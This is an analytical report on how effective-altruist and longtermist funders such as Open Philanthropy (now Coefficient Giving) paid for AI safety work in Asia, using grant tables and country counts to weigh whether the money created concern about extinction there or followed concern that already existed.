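# Effective-altruist and longtermist funding for AI safety in Asia: where the money went and whether concern about extinction depended on it

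## The funders, and two accounts of what their money does

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out which uses of money and working time do the most good, then give and choose jobs accordingly. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, and local groups now meet in many cities. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who believe that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, so longtermists give heavy weight to even a small chance of it. Berkey, an early member who later found himself far from the movement's centre, said in 34th Street (2026) that global poverty becomes "a rounding error" from this standpoint.

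The rationalist community overlaps with EA and is slightly older. It grew up around the shared blog LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. In 2000 Yudkowsky had founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that outdoes humans at any cognitive task. By 2005, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, its staff had come to think that such a machine might do humanity great harm, or even cause its extinction. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford worked on the same problem, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced it to a wider readership.

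People use "AI safety" to mean different things. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts from the simplest definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and then observes that this definition fits poorly with how many researchers and organisations in the field talk. This report distinguishes two framings. The extinction-risk framing treats AI safety as the prevention of human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Its best-known example is the one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The responsible-AI framing treats AI safety as the prevention of present harms such as bias, privacy loss, fraud and unreliable products. AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign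 group, is a clear example. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the group commits to working on immediate problems and takes long-term risks seriously, but rejects AGI as the sole focus of policy.

As that example suggests, an organisation can hold both concerns. Campos and Schiff list a good deal of common ground, including privacy, manipulation, job losses and independent auditing, and warn that dividing the field into two camps misrepresents many of the people in it. The framing lies in the reasons people give for their work, and research topics are an unreliable guide to it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the safety tradition from Bostrom and Yudkowsky to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned their philosophical worry into five technical problems. One of the five is robustness to distributional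 shift, which means that a system keeps working when conditions differ from those of its training. A laboratory in Seoul might study that for self-driving cars without ever considering extinction.

### Who pays, and how a grant reaches someone

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is by far the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune still supplies most of the budget. Longview Philanthropy advises very rich donors and mostly moves money by recommending grants to them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and, since 2026, some of Moskovitz's. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects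 from 2017 until August 2026, when its parent, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. The Astralis Foundation, a British and Swedish body, pools money from more than a dozen donors and lists Asia, including China, among its main interests.

A grant can start with the funder, an applicant or a third party. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest that the online grant platform Manifund keeps up to date, describes the first route as the usual one at Coefficient Giving, where staff research a field, decide what it lacks and approach the people who could supply it. Astralis also works this way and takes no unsolicited requests. Applications matter more for small sums and for field-building, which means paying for the courses, groups, conferences, offices and fellowships that bring people into a field. Coefficient Giving keeps an open call for field-building and aims to decide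 on applications within three months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also takes applications, which a panel of part-time recommenders judges.

The third party is an intermediary, an organisation that receives a grant and spends it through others or in another country. Some intermediaries are regranters, who hold a budget and choose recipients themselves, and others are fiscal sponsors, who lend their legal status and bank account to a group that has neither. One example of an intermediary is BlueDot Impact, which began in 2022 as a provider of AI safety courses. Coefficient Giving gave it a three-year grant for general support in 2025, and in September 2026 handed BlueDot its programme for people changing careers. BlueDot now makes its own grants, many of them small. If a student in Jakarta won one, her name would appear in BlueDot's records, but Coefficient Giving's records would list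 only a grant to a training organisation with headquarters in San Francisco.

How these funders choose causes bears on whether money or concern came first. Coefficient Giving (2025) ranks causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), tractability (how far more money would help) and neglectedness (how little other philanthropy goes to it). A funder that looks for neglected causes will tend to support a subject before it has many local backers. This happened with pandemics. Longtermists had named biosecurity as a grave risk by 2014, and Open Philanthropy funded research on pandemic preparedness at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere before COVID-19. The grants did not create the danger. An early grant is therefore little evidence of whether a worry has merit, and the narrower question for Asia is who persuaded whom, and in what order.

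Funders also choose among applicants by how they frame their work. Project Tailwind, the call for founders that Coefficient Giving opened in September 2026, automatically screens out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Someone who plans to check lending software for caste or gender bias has to seek funding elsewhere or describe the plan in other terms. So there is good reason to expect the money to affect how applicants describe their work, whether or not it changes what they believe.

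### The charge that the money made the concern

Politico made the charge widely known in October 2023. According to Fortune's (2023) summary, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and influential think tanks, where they could work directly on AI policy. Critics feared that this network was drawing Washington's attention to long-term risks and away from nearer ones. About a week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several well-financed new policy groups in the city, most with ties to EA and some pressing for limits on advanced models.

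This reporting shows that one source of money paid for a number of influential posts, but not what the fellows believed beforehand. A programme that recruits people who already worry about AI and places them in officials' offices changes who those officials work with without changing anyone's beliefs. Even so, the officials may hear that worry far more often than others, and that would also be an effect of the money.

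Two years later, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, went further. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that Open Philanthropy's funding had bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI, and he cited polling from China in support. Comparing countries, as he does, is the right sort of test, but countries differ in much besides the grants they receive, and income growth, press freedom and experience of earlier technologies could each affect poll results.

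Academic critics focus more on what sustains a belief than on who funds a campaign. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Each reinforces the others. A forecast of early AGI makes a career in safety look urgent, new recruits write research for the forums, and forecasters draw on the forums for the next forecast. In this account, money speeds up the cycle. The paper attributes the ideas' entry into the mainstream in 2022 partly to the FTX Future Fund, through which Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, financed EA and longtermist causes.

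Later writers have developed the institutional side of this analysis. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws two worries from it, that the community relies on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy, and proposes mandatory research transparency as a remedy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds "overlapping funding networks" to the things that bind the community, and objects that AI companies design their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a friendlier critique in Transformer, argues that researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual system outside the universities and may have lost some of the universities' strengths in doing so.

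According to the notes to *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Ahmed thinks much of AI safety is rooted in American anti-China sentiment, the fear that an authoritarian rival will build AGI first. If AI safety arguments depend mostly on that fear, they should be less persuasive outside America. A researcher in Beijing has no reason to share it, and one in Singapore or Delhi has little. Talk of extinction in those places would then need another explanation, and foreign money would be an obvious candidate. But if researchers there came to the same worry through their own reasoning and without that money, American rivalry with China would explain less than Ahmed thinks.

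*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) makes a different argument from this work, though critics often cite them together. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven linked movements, including transhumanism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the wish to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, and hold that its builders use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. On this view the ideology came first and attracted the billions, most of which went into building AI, with a minor share going to safety grants. The paper attacks the worth of the ideas, and offers little support for the claim that philanthropic grants led people to adopt them.

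### The reply that the concern came first

The best argument against the funder's critics is that concern about extinction in the English-speaking world came before the large grants, so the grants cannot have created it. MIRI turned to extinction risk in 2005 with the backing of a small group of private donors, and *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk began in 2015 according to the funder, or 2016 according to Campos and Schiff. The grants may still have enlarged the concern, and the funder's own account helps its critics on this point. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, says that it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety seven years before ChatGPT. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that very few philanthropists then thought seriously about the risks, and that the organisation paid mostly for talent pipelines and early research centres while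 leaving grantees free to explore different approaches.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson answered Sacks directly, Fortune reported, and rejected the picture of science-fiction doom. The spokesperson pointed out that leaders across the political spectrum see unprecedented risks in AI, and described the funder's grants as support for thoughtful, nonpartisan work. A funder would be expected to say this, so the history of the spending is better evidence against the idea of a publicity campaign. Campos and Schiff, who criticize the movement on this point, describe an elite project that treated AI risk as a technical puzzle, focused on researchers and companies, and barely reached the general public until late 2022. A funder that wanted to frighten the public would be unlikely to work that way.

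Some scientists who raised concerns about AI already had reputations and salaries that did not depend on such grants. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Prize winner and a founder of the neural-network methods behind current systems, resigned from Google in 2023, citing his growing worry about AI risks. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Prize winner, signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and hundreds of professors signed the extinction statement. But the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Elon Musk had backed with $10 million in 2015, published the pause letter. In that case, a donor-backed organisation gave independent scientists an occasion to express their own convictions. Experts were divided. Campos and Schiff report that people closer to the AI ethics side thought such concerns overblown, even pseudoscientific, and a distraction from bias and privacy.

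Some of the suspicion concerns the donors' financial interests more than their ideas. TNW argued in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on the market value of AI companies, because much of the new philanthropic money will come from people who own shares in them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive told Semafor, in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that his organisation does not have the same personal stakes as other players. In October 2026 the organisation announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the for-profit AI companies they invest in and would donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. That removes one motive for slanting policy grants, but it does not affect whether the grants spread a belief.

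Effective altruists approach the causal question by asking what would have happened without the grant. Campos and Schiff illustrate this with the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave to OpenAI. Some in the community say the money sped up a dangerous race. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised money slightly earlier or from other backers, so the grant changed little except the donor's say in the company. The same question applies on a smaller scale to a grant for a reading group in Tokyo or Bangalore. The grant may only have paid for a room where people would have talked anyway, or perhaps nobody would have come without it.

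### A common cause, and how to tell the accounts apart

Funding and concern might also have risen together because of a common cause. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months politicians and the public were discussing AI. Campos and Schiff report that public and official worry grew and that Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for policy and governance. Matsakis also tied Washington's interest in regulation to ChatGPT, in the same article that described the new think tanks. The international AI summits are another possible cause. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea co-hosted the next in Seoul in 2024, and India hosted one in New Delhi in February 2026. Each gave its host government a reason to form a position on AI safety, whether or not any foundation had a grantee there.

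The three accounts lead to different expectations about what one should find in a given place.

| | Money created the concern | Concern came first | A common cause moved both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Grants arrive, and talk of extinction follows | Local researchers or writers raise extinction before any foreign grant | Both rise soon after the same outside event, and concern also rises where no grants went |
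| Who voices it | Grantees, their staff and people who took their courses | People without grants, often with secure academic posts | Officials, journalists and scientists, as well as grantees |
| When grants stop | The talk fades | The talk goes on, with fewer events and paid staff | The talk follows the news more closely than the budget |

Whether the concern or the money came first is the easiest of these to check and the easiest to misread. Funders usually look for people who already do the work, so an individual grantee will nearly always have had the concern before the money, even where grants later drew in everybody else. It is more useful to compare grantees with people the funder did not pay. If extinction becomes a local topic only among grantees and their students, the evidence favors the money-first account, however sincere the first recipient was. Applicants can also learn the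 funder's vocabulary before they apply, in which case the prospect of a grant led them to use it.

Cases in which grants stop would be the most informative, but they are rare. The largest is the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's exchange, in November 2022, which ended the Future Fund within a year of its launch. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards. This doesn't rule out the idea that money held it together, because Open Philanthropy and Tallinn kept giving, and ChatGPT appeared in the same month that FTX failed. The result fits all three accounts. A small group in one Asian city that lost its only foreign grant would be a cleaner test, because no other donor's money would hide the effect.

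### Money, people and texts

The question of whether "EA funding" reached a country combines three things that can arrive separately: grants, people and texts. A grant is a payment with a date and a recipient, and the funder may publish it. The people include students who return from Oxford or Berkeley with a new interest, visiting fellows, and organisers who move to Singapore for the tax rate or a spouse's job and start discussion groups. Texts spread most easily, since anyone with an internet connection can read LessWrong, a translation of *Superintelligence* or the notes to a free course.

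Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus society, reads Bostrom, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers in the evenings. The student receives no grant and is persuaded by books and acquaintances. A donor may have paid for the society's food or the forum's servers, but a list of grants would not include the student. If she had lived in Osaka, the list would not show that the ideas had reached Japan.

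Ideas about extinction risk from AI can spread in a country without grants, and grants can fund work that isn't motivated by those ideas. For example, a foreign foundation might pay a university group for technical work that the group describes only in terms of reliability. Unlike books, grants can pay for salaries and an office, which helps scattered readers form an organisation that meets every week and that officials and journalists can call. Where many people had read the texts but few had received money, one would expect private interest and few institutions. Where grants came but few people had read the texts, an institution with a small following is more likely. If a scientist with no grant and no ties to effective-altruist or longtermist communities made a public statement about the risk, it would be hard to credit to the funders, though the scientist might have read the same books.

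## Where Open Philanthropy's AI grants went, counted by place

Open Philanthropy's public records list the recipient, sum and purpose of each grant, but usually not the country. The country is easy to work out for a university, but harder for an organisation that runs events in several countries or passes money on to others, and much of the money that might have reached Asia went through such organisations. Three rules for assigning grants to countries are reasonable. The seat rule assigns a grant to the country where the recipient has its main office, the work rule to the country where the recipient spends the money, and the participant rule to the home countries of the people who attend, study or draw a salary because of the grant.

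The choice of counting rule matters a lot for grantees such as FAR.AI, a Californian non-profit founded in 2022 that does technical research on AI safety and runs workshops for researchers and officials. Open Philanthropy gave it about $29 million in 2025, and it later opened an office in Singapore. Under the seat rule, the whole grant counts as going to the United States and none of it to Asia.

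Applying the work rule requires a budget, but FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), gives only a list of purposes. The total of over $30 million covers every funder in 2025, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a governance team working with official bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union, and support more than 20 fellows a year. It also planned to hold its Alignment Workshop three times a year instead of twice and take it to new regions including Asia, which is the list's only mention of Asia.

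An earlier grant gives some idea of what the workshops cost. According to Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*, FAR.AI received $1.8 million in April 2024 for two years of events, outreach and related programmes, or $900,000 a year. If events still cost that much and a third of them took place in Asia, Asia's share under the work rule would be about $300,000 a year. The true figure is probably higher, because FAR.AI expected its events to grow a great deal and the Singapore office has its own costs, but it would still be a small part of $29 million.

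The participant rule gives the largest Asian share and is the hardest to apply. It would count both an Indian engineer who spends a year in Berkeley as a fellow and a professor from Beijing who flies to a three-day workshop. FAR.AI puts past attendance at its events in the thousands but doesn't break it down by country. Even with that breakdown, there would be no obvious way to convert the number of participants into dollars.

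FAR.AI is another intermediary. Its page *Grantmaking* describes a programme for academics and independent researchers, funded by a separate $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy. One award went to Nicholas Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley, for work on explaining the decisions of AI systems that outplay humans at chess and Go. As with BlueDot's small grants, an award to someone in Seoul would not have appeared in Open Philanthropy's records. FAR.AI considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, so someone in Seoul would have needed to know such an expert.

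The counts below place each grant where the recipient had its headquarters at the time of the award, because recipients' names are public and their budgets mostly are not. They list work in Asia by organisations based elsewhere separately. "Asia" here means East, South and Southeast Asia, which leaves out recipients in Israel and Turkey. Some recipients have since moved. BlueDot Impact, the course provider, was in London when it won its $25.6 million grant in June 2025 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, so the grant counts as British.

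### The totals, and what is missing from them

Coefficient Giving lists most of its AI grants under the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the rest under the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund. Manifund added up both lists from the funder's pages for its November 2026 bulletin. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund had 189 grants worth $324.3 million for 2025 and 75 worth $240.6 million for 2026 so far, so its average grant rose from about $1.7 million to $3.2 million. The GCR Opportunities Fund had 43 grants worth $85.0 million for 2025 and 13 worth $46.3 million for 2026 so far.

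These totals are too low, as the funder's other statements show. In his letter on 2025, Coefficient Giving's chief executive reported more than 200 grants that year for technical AI safety alone, while the list for the whole Navigating Transformative AI Fund, which also covers policy, has 189. The gap for 2026 is much wider. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by the head of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grantmaking, puts commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Both public lists together show $286.9 million for 2026 up to mid-October, less than the August figure alone.

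Manifund identified three of the missing grants: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical laboratory in Berkeley; and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. Together they total at least $240 million, about as much as the larger fund's list shows for the whole year. Some of the gap is due to delay, since Coefficient Giving lists grants after making them and sometimes changes their dates. In two weeks of September 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million.

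Other payments may never appear. Open Philanthropy said on one Indian project's page that it does not usually publish pages for contractor agreements, under which it buys work instead of making a grant. Coefficient Giving also recommends projects to other donors. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all its causes, and Good Ventures' own records would not cover that money.

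The omissions probably distort a count by country in two directions. The missing grants that the funder has announced are very large, and none went to a recognisably Asian organisation, so adding them would make the Asian share smaller. Contracts are more likely to be small and to go to individuals, so adding them could make it larger. The public list would miss a translator in Osaka on a $20,000 contract, for example.

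Only rounded figures are available for the programme's whole history. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, the programme's page before the renaming, gives a running total of more than 320 grants and more than $450 million. Longterm Wiki's copy of the successor page, from March 2026, gives more than 480 grants.

### Recipients by country

The public list of grants is too incomplete to rank the fifty largest AI grants and sort them by place. It lacks Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, and the funder made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026, the year for which the list is least complete. The largest awards it has announced went to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch AI, an American research group that tracks AI progress and received $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post about its expansion mentions no Asian organisation.

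Ordinary grants can be sorted more consistently. The version of Good Ventures' *Grants Database* that ends in June 2025 has 2,259 entries. Of the newest twenty, thirteen are for AI risk or for building the field of catastrophic risk. Two Open Philanthropy lists from about the same period, one covering all its causes and one with many of its AI grants, add twelve more once duplicates are removed. Together, the 25 entries are worth $59.2 million.

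| Seat of the recipient | Entries | Amount | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | $20.5 million | RAND, MIT, Redwood Research, Carnegie Mellon |
| Britain | 8 | $34.0 million | BlueDot Impact, GovAI, London Initiative for Safe AI |
| Canada | 1 | $2.0 million | Mila, a research institute in Montreal |
| Australia | 1 | $0.6 million | Good Ancestors, a policy group |
| Elsewhere in Europe, or hard to place | 4 | $2.0 million | ML4Good's bootcamps, a workshop at a travelling conference |
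| East, South and Southeast Asia | 0 | 0 | |

Britain leads only because of the BlueDot grant. Without it, the British total would be $8.4 million.

The absence of Asian recipients among these 25 entries is limited evidence about Asia's share of all the AI grants. Even if the entries were a random sample, there would be a one in twenty chance of finding no Asian recipients if about one in nine grants went to Asia. The sample is not random, since the entries come from roughly one year. They do show that in 2025 a typical grant went to an American or British university, think tank or training programme. Finding out whether any grants went to Asia requires searching for Asian recipients by name.

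### The AI-related grants that reached Asia

The search found very little. The clearest case is a $7,000 grant for a university course on responsible and safe AI, described in Open Philanthropy's *International Institute of Information Technology Hyderabad AI Systems Course*. The rest of the money went to translation. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for Effective Altruism Related Translation Projects*, last updated in April 2025, reports that the funder spent about $1,766,000 on translating English texts about effective altruism, existential risk, rationality and related subjects into other languages. The table also includes two organisations based outside Asia whose work or participants are partly Asian.

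| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Counts for Asia by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Institute of Information Technology, Hyderabad (India) | before November 2025 | $7,000 | University course on responsible and safe AI | Seat |
| EA Japan | by March 2024 | Part of the $1,766,000 | Translation into Japanese | Seat |
| Effective Altruism Việt Nam | March 2024 to April 2025 | At most about $221,000 | Translation into Vietnamese | Seat |
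| Individual translators | by March 2024 | Part of the $1,766,000 | Translation into Japanese, Korean and Hindi | Seat, if they live there |
| Safe AI Forum | before November 2025 | $1,167,513 in two grants | Work on AI policy | Participants |
| FAR.AI | 2025 | About $29 million | Research, fellowships and workshops | Work and participants, in small part |

The figure for Vietnam is inferred from two versions of the same page. In March 2024 Open Philanthropy gave the total as $1,545,047 and listed the same recipients as in the later version, except the Vietnamese group. By April 2025 the total had risen by about $221,000. The Vietnamese grant was at most that amount unless another recipient's sum went down, and it was smaller if some of the increase went to existing projects.

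No public record divides the rest by language, so only a rough estimate is possible. The recipients worked in fifteen languages. If each language had received an equal share, about $118,000, the four Asian languages in this count (Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Hindi) would have received a total of about $470,000. The real figure could easily be lower. In March 2023 an Open Philanthropy staff member wrote that the funder had received comparatively few applications for Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese and was particularly keen to see more.

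Including the Hyderabad course, the seat rule gives Asia roughly half a million dollars, about a tenth of one per cent of the more than $450 million in AI grants made by 2025. The estimate is crude, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten for Asia's share to reach one per cent. Counting all of the Safe AI Forum's money, because Chinese scientists take part in its meetings, raises the total to about $1.6 million, still under half of one per cent.

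Most of the money paid for translating the texts into Asian languages, and a small part paid for a course that was not explicitly about extinction. This purpose matters more here than the amount, because translation is the most direct way foreign money could have created concern about extinction in Japan or Korea. It reaches people who would not have read the English. The applicants already knew the material. In *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program*, the staff member describing the scheme asked for people who enjoyed effective-altruist writing and were fluent in another language, though they could also hire professional translators with no interest in it. So the grants came after the applicants' interest but before that of any readers they won. The number of readers is unknown. The staff member also conceded that translations still had to be distributed, and that readers without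 English might struggle to act on their interest because the movement's jobs and events were mostly elsewhere.

By then the funder had made about 40 translation grants worth around $950,000, an average of about $24,000 each. In November 2023 it stopped funding part-time translation, citing its team's limited capacity, and asked instead for people who would run translation projects full-time for at least six months.

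Chinese is not among the languages Open Philanthropy funded, nor was it on the list of languages the staff member hoped to see. The staff member agreed with an earlier warning that political considerations call for caution in some languages, without saying which, and named French, Spanish and Japanese as less risky. One commenter suggested Mandarin, arguing that influential Chinese effective altruists might help reduce risks from an AI race. Politics is a reasonable guess for why Chinese is absent, but the funder did not confirm it. Hindi was also missing at first. When another commenter asked why, the staff member replied that the list did not rule out any language, and Hindi later appeared among the funded languages.

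### Health, animals and data: the funder's other work in the region

Perhaps Open Philanthropy gave little to Asia for AI because it found Asia hard to fund. Grants to foreign charities require more paperwork, some governments restrict foreign donations, and staff in California cannot easily visit a grantee in Delhi. If these obstacles were the main reason, they should also have limited its grants to Asia for other causes.

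Open Philanthropy recommended $33,433,533 over five years to Evidence Action, an American charity, to help the governments of Andhra Pradesh and Madhya Pradesh install devices that add chlorine to piped water. GiveWell had recommended the grant, which is about seventy times the estimate for all the AI-related money that reached Asia. Smaller grants went to several other Asian countries, and many are close enough in size to the AI grants to compare easily.

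| Recipient | Where the work is | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Action | India | $33,433,533 over five years | Chlorinating water in two states |
| Data for India | India | $600,000 over two years | Analysis of health and development data |
| World Animal Protection | Several Asian countries | $600,000 | Farm animal welfare |
| IDinsight | India | $282,000 | Public health surveys |
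| Against Malaria Foundation Korea | South Korea | $240,000 | Operating expenses |
| Indian Institute of Technology Delhi | South Asia | $228,000 over three years | Air quality sensors |
| Janaagraha | India | $194,920 | Assessment of air quality grants |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Japan | $150,000 | Opening a local office |
| Global Health Innovative Technology Fund | Japan | $125,000 | Raising money from Japanese companies |
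| Animal Nepal | Nepal | $55,000 | Final grant for animal welfare |

Evidence Action is American, so under the seat rule its grant would count for the United States, and most of the money in this table would no longer count for Asia. Using the seat rule for AI and the work rule for water would exaggerate the difference. Without Evidence Action, the other nine grants total about $2.5 million, five times the estimate for AI. Several went directly to Asian institutions. Open Philanthropy's *Indian Institute of Technology Delhi — Air Quality Sensors in South Asia* shows that the funder was paying an Indian university by February 2021. The Korean arm of the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies mosquito nets, received its $240,000 in June 2025, in the same batch as the thirteen AI and field-building grants that went elsewhere.

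The two complete lists of grants have 45 entries in total. None of the 19 for AI and catastrophic-risk field-building was for Asia, compared with five of the other 26. If cause and place were unrelated, all five Asian entries would fall among the other causes about one time in nineteen. This suggests a link, but the numbers are small and come from a single year.

Legal barriers are therefore not enough to explain the gap in India, Korea, Japan or Nepal. The $7,000 for Hyderabad also shows that AI money could reach an Indian institution. But the evidence is mostly about established bodies. India requires most charities to obtain government registration before they accept foreign money, which is much easier for a large institute than for three graduates who want to start a discussion group. None of the ten grants went to China, Hong Kong or Singapore. For China in particular, where foreign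 funding of anything close to policy is sensitive, the comparison cannot separate legal and political obstacles from lack of interest.

Distance explains where the grants went even less well. Sydney is farther from San Francisco than Tokyo is, yet Good Ancestors received $580,236 to press for measures against catastrophic risk in Australian policy, while no AI policy grant went to a recipient in Japan. Australia shares a language with the funder and has long had an active effective altruism community. The effects of these two advantages are hard to separate, but English alone cannot explain the pattern, because Singapore and much of the Indian elite also work in it.

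A simpler reason may be where the problems are. Unsafe water kills people in Andhra Pradesh, so a funder that wants to prevent those deaths must work there. Open Philanthropy thinks the danger from AI comes from a few companies and governments, most of them American. On that view, a researcher in Berkeley or an adviser in Washington is better placed to work on the problem than one in Jakarta. Two of the grants in richer Asian countries were meant more to draw on local resources than to meet local need. Open Philanthropy paid the Global Health Innovative Technology Fund to raise money from Japan's private sector, and Good Ventures' *Renaissance Philanthropy — Japanese Office* aimed to support research and development in Japan through an organisation that advises philanthropists. China has leading AI companies of its own, so the same reasoning would give a funder a strong motive to work there.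 A low total for Chinese AI safety is therefore the one that most needs another explanation, such as political risk.

### The reasons the funder gives

Coefficient Giving does not present the geography of its grants as a choice. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was open to applicants from any country. It warned that grants to organisations without charitable status under American law need extra checks, and that local rules on foreign money could cause delays. The funder's health grants show that it accepts such delays when it wants the work done.

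The call's criteria for choosing among applicants probably matter more. The funder preferred researchers at established institutions such as think tanks and academic laboratories, and people with a record of good research. It warned against new organisations with broad aims. It also said that knowing the perspective behind its AI grants would probably improve an applicant's chances, though many strong applicants would disagree with its staff. These criteria don't mention countries, but where there is no field of AI safety, hardly anyone has a record in it, and the people who know the funder's perspective will mostly be those who have already read its preferred authors or studied abroad. An excellent lawyer in Seoul who had never come across the idea of catastrophic AI risk would start with a worse chance than a mediocre lawyer in Oxford who knew the idea.

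Under the call, a first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Coefficient Giving suggested that smaller projects ideally look to other funders, though they could still apply. The Hyderabad grant was less than a twentieth of $200,000, and the average translation grant was about an eighth of it.

The reason the funder emphasises most is a shortage of staff, which its September 2026 post describes as the main thing preventing it from doing more. Its recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes the same shortage across the field, where dozens of donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years but only a handful of people can vet the projects. According to that post, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, equal to over 4,000 grants the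 size of the Hyderabad one. Even if a small grant needs much less checking than a large one, a busy grantmaker has reason to favour large organisations, and Asia had few of those in this field.

This reason is believable, but it cannot explain everything. The chief executive's letter also describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a summer programme that was then a side project of some students connected with Stanford. Its first group had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It is now MATS, which trains about 100 researchers at a time and is one of the examples the funder is proudest of. The chief executive concedes that helping to create new grantees takes far more work per dollar at first, but argues that it can be worthwhile later. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to take a chance on something tiny when the founders were near people it knew. Its records up to 2025 show no similar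 grant to a research programme in Asia. One possible reason is that nobody asked, as the shortage of translation applications suggests. Another is that the funder's staff knew fewer people there who could point them to the right students.

How the Asian grants arose gives some support to the second reason. According to the pages for the Hyderabad course and the translation projects, Open Philanthropy had sought applications, so these recipients reached it through open calls. The Hyderabad course seems to have answered the call for courses, in which Open Philanthropy gave as model syllabuses "Preventing Human Extinction" and "The End of the World", alongside courses on effective altruism and on AI and economic growth. Open Philanthropy offered to pay for a lecturer's summer salary, time off from other teaching, student assistants and guest speakers.

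Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through searches by its own staff, which depend on whom they already know, so an open call gives a stranger in Hyderabad a way to introduce himself. It closed its AI governance call to spend more staff time on work it initiates itself, and its grants for people changing careers have gone to BlueDot. Applicants in Asia with smaller plans now depend more on the open call for field-building and on funders that routinely make grants of $5,000 or $50,000.

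## Smaller funders and the local groups they paid

Organisers in Manila or Taipei whose plans were too small for Open Philanthropy could try two other obvious funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Both accepted applications from people they didn't know, and both gave mainly to reduce the danger AI poses to human survival. If foreign money spread concern about extinction in Asia, some of that money probably came through these two funds.

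### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* begin with a round of about $2 million at the end of 2019. In 2025 the fund recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants, all of it Jaan Tallinn's money. Its main round for 2026 came to $63.13 million across 115 grants, and Manifund reports that Dustin Moskovitz is supplying $29.03 million of that and Tallinn the rest. Moskovitz also funds Coefficient Giving, so a group that it turns down and that then applies to this fund is still asking partly for his money.

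The fund calls its method the S-Process, short for simulation process. Twelve part-time recommenders judged the 2025 applications. For each one, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do, so that the first $50,000 might score high and the next $200,000 much lower. Tallinn draws similar curves to show how far he wants to defer to each recommender. Software combines the curves and simulates many ways of delegating the money, the recommenders revise their curves as they talk, and Tallinn makes the last changes. The fund designed the system to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes, which should help unusual proposals from Asia.

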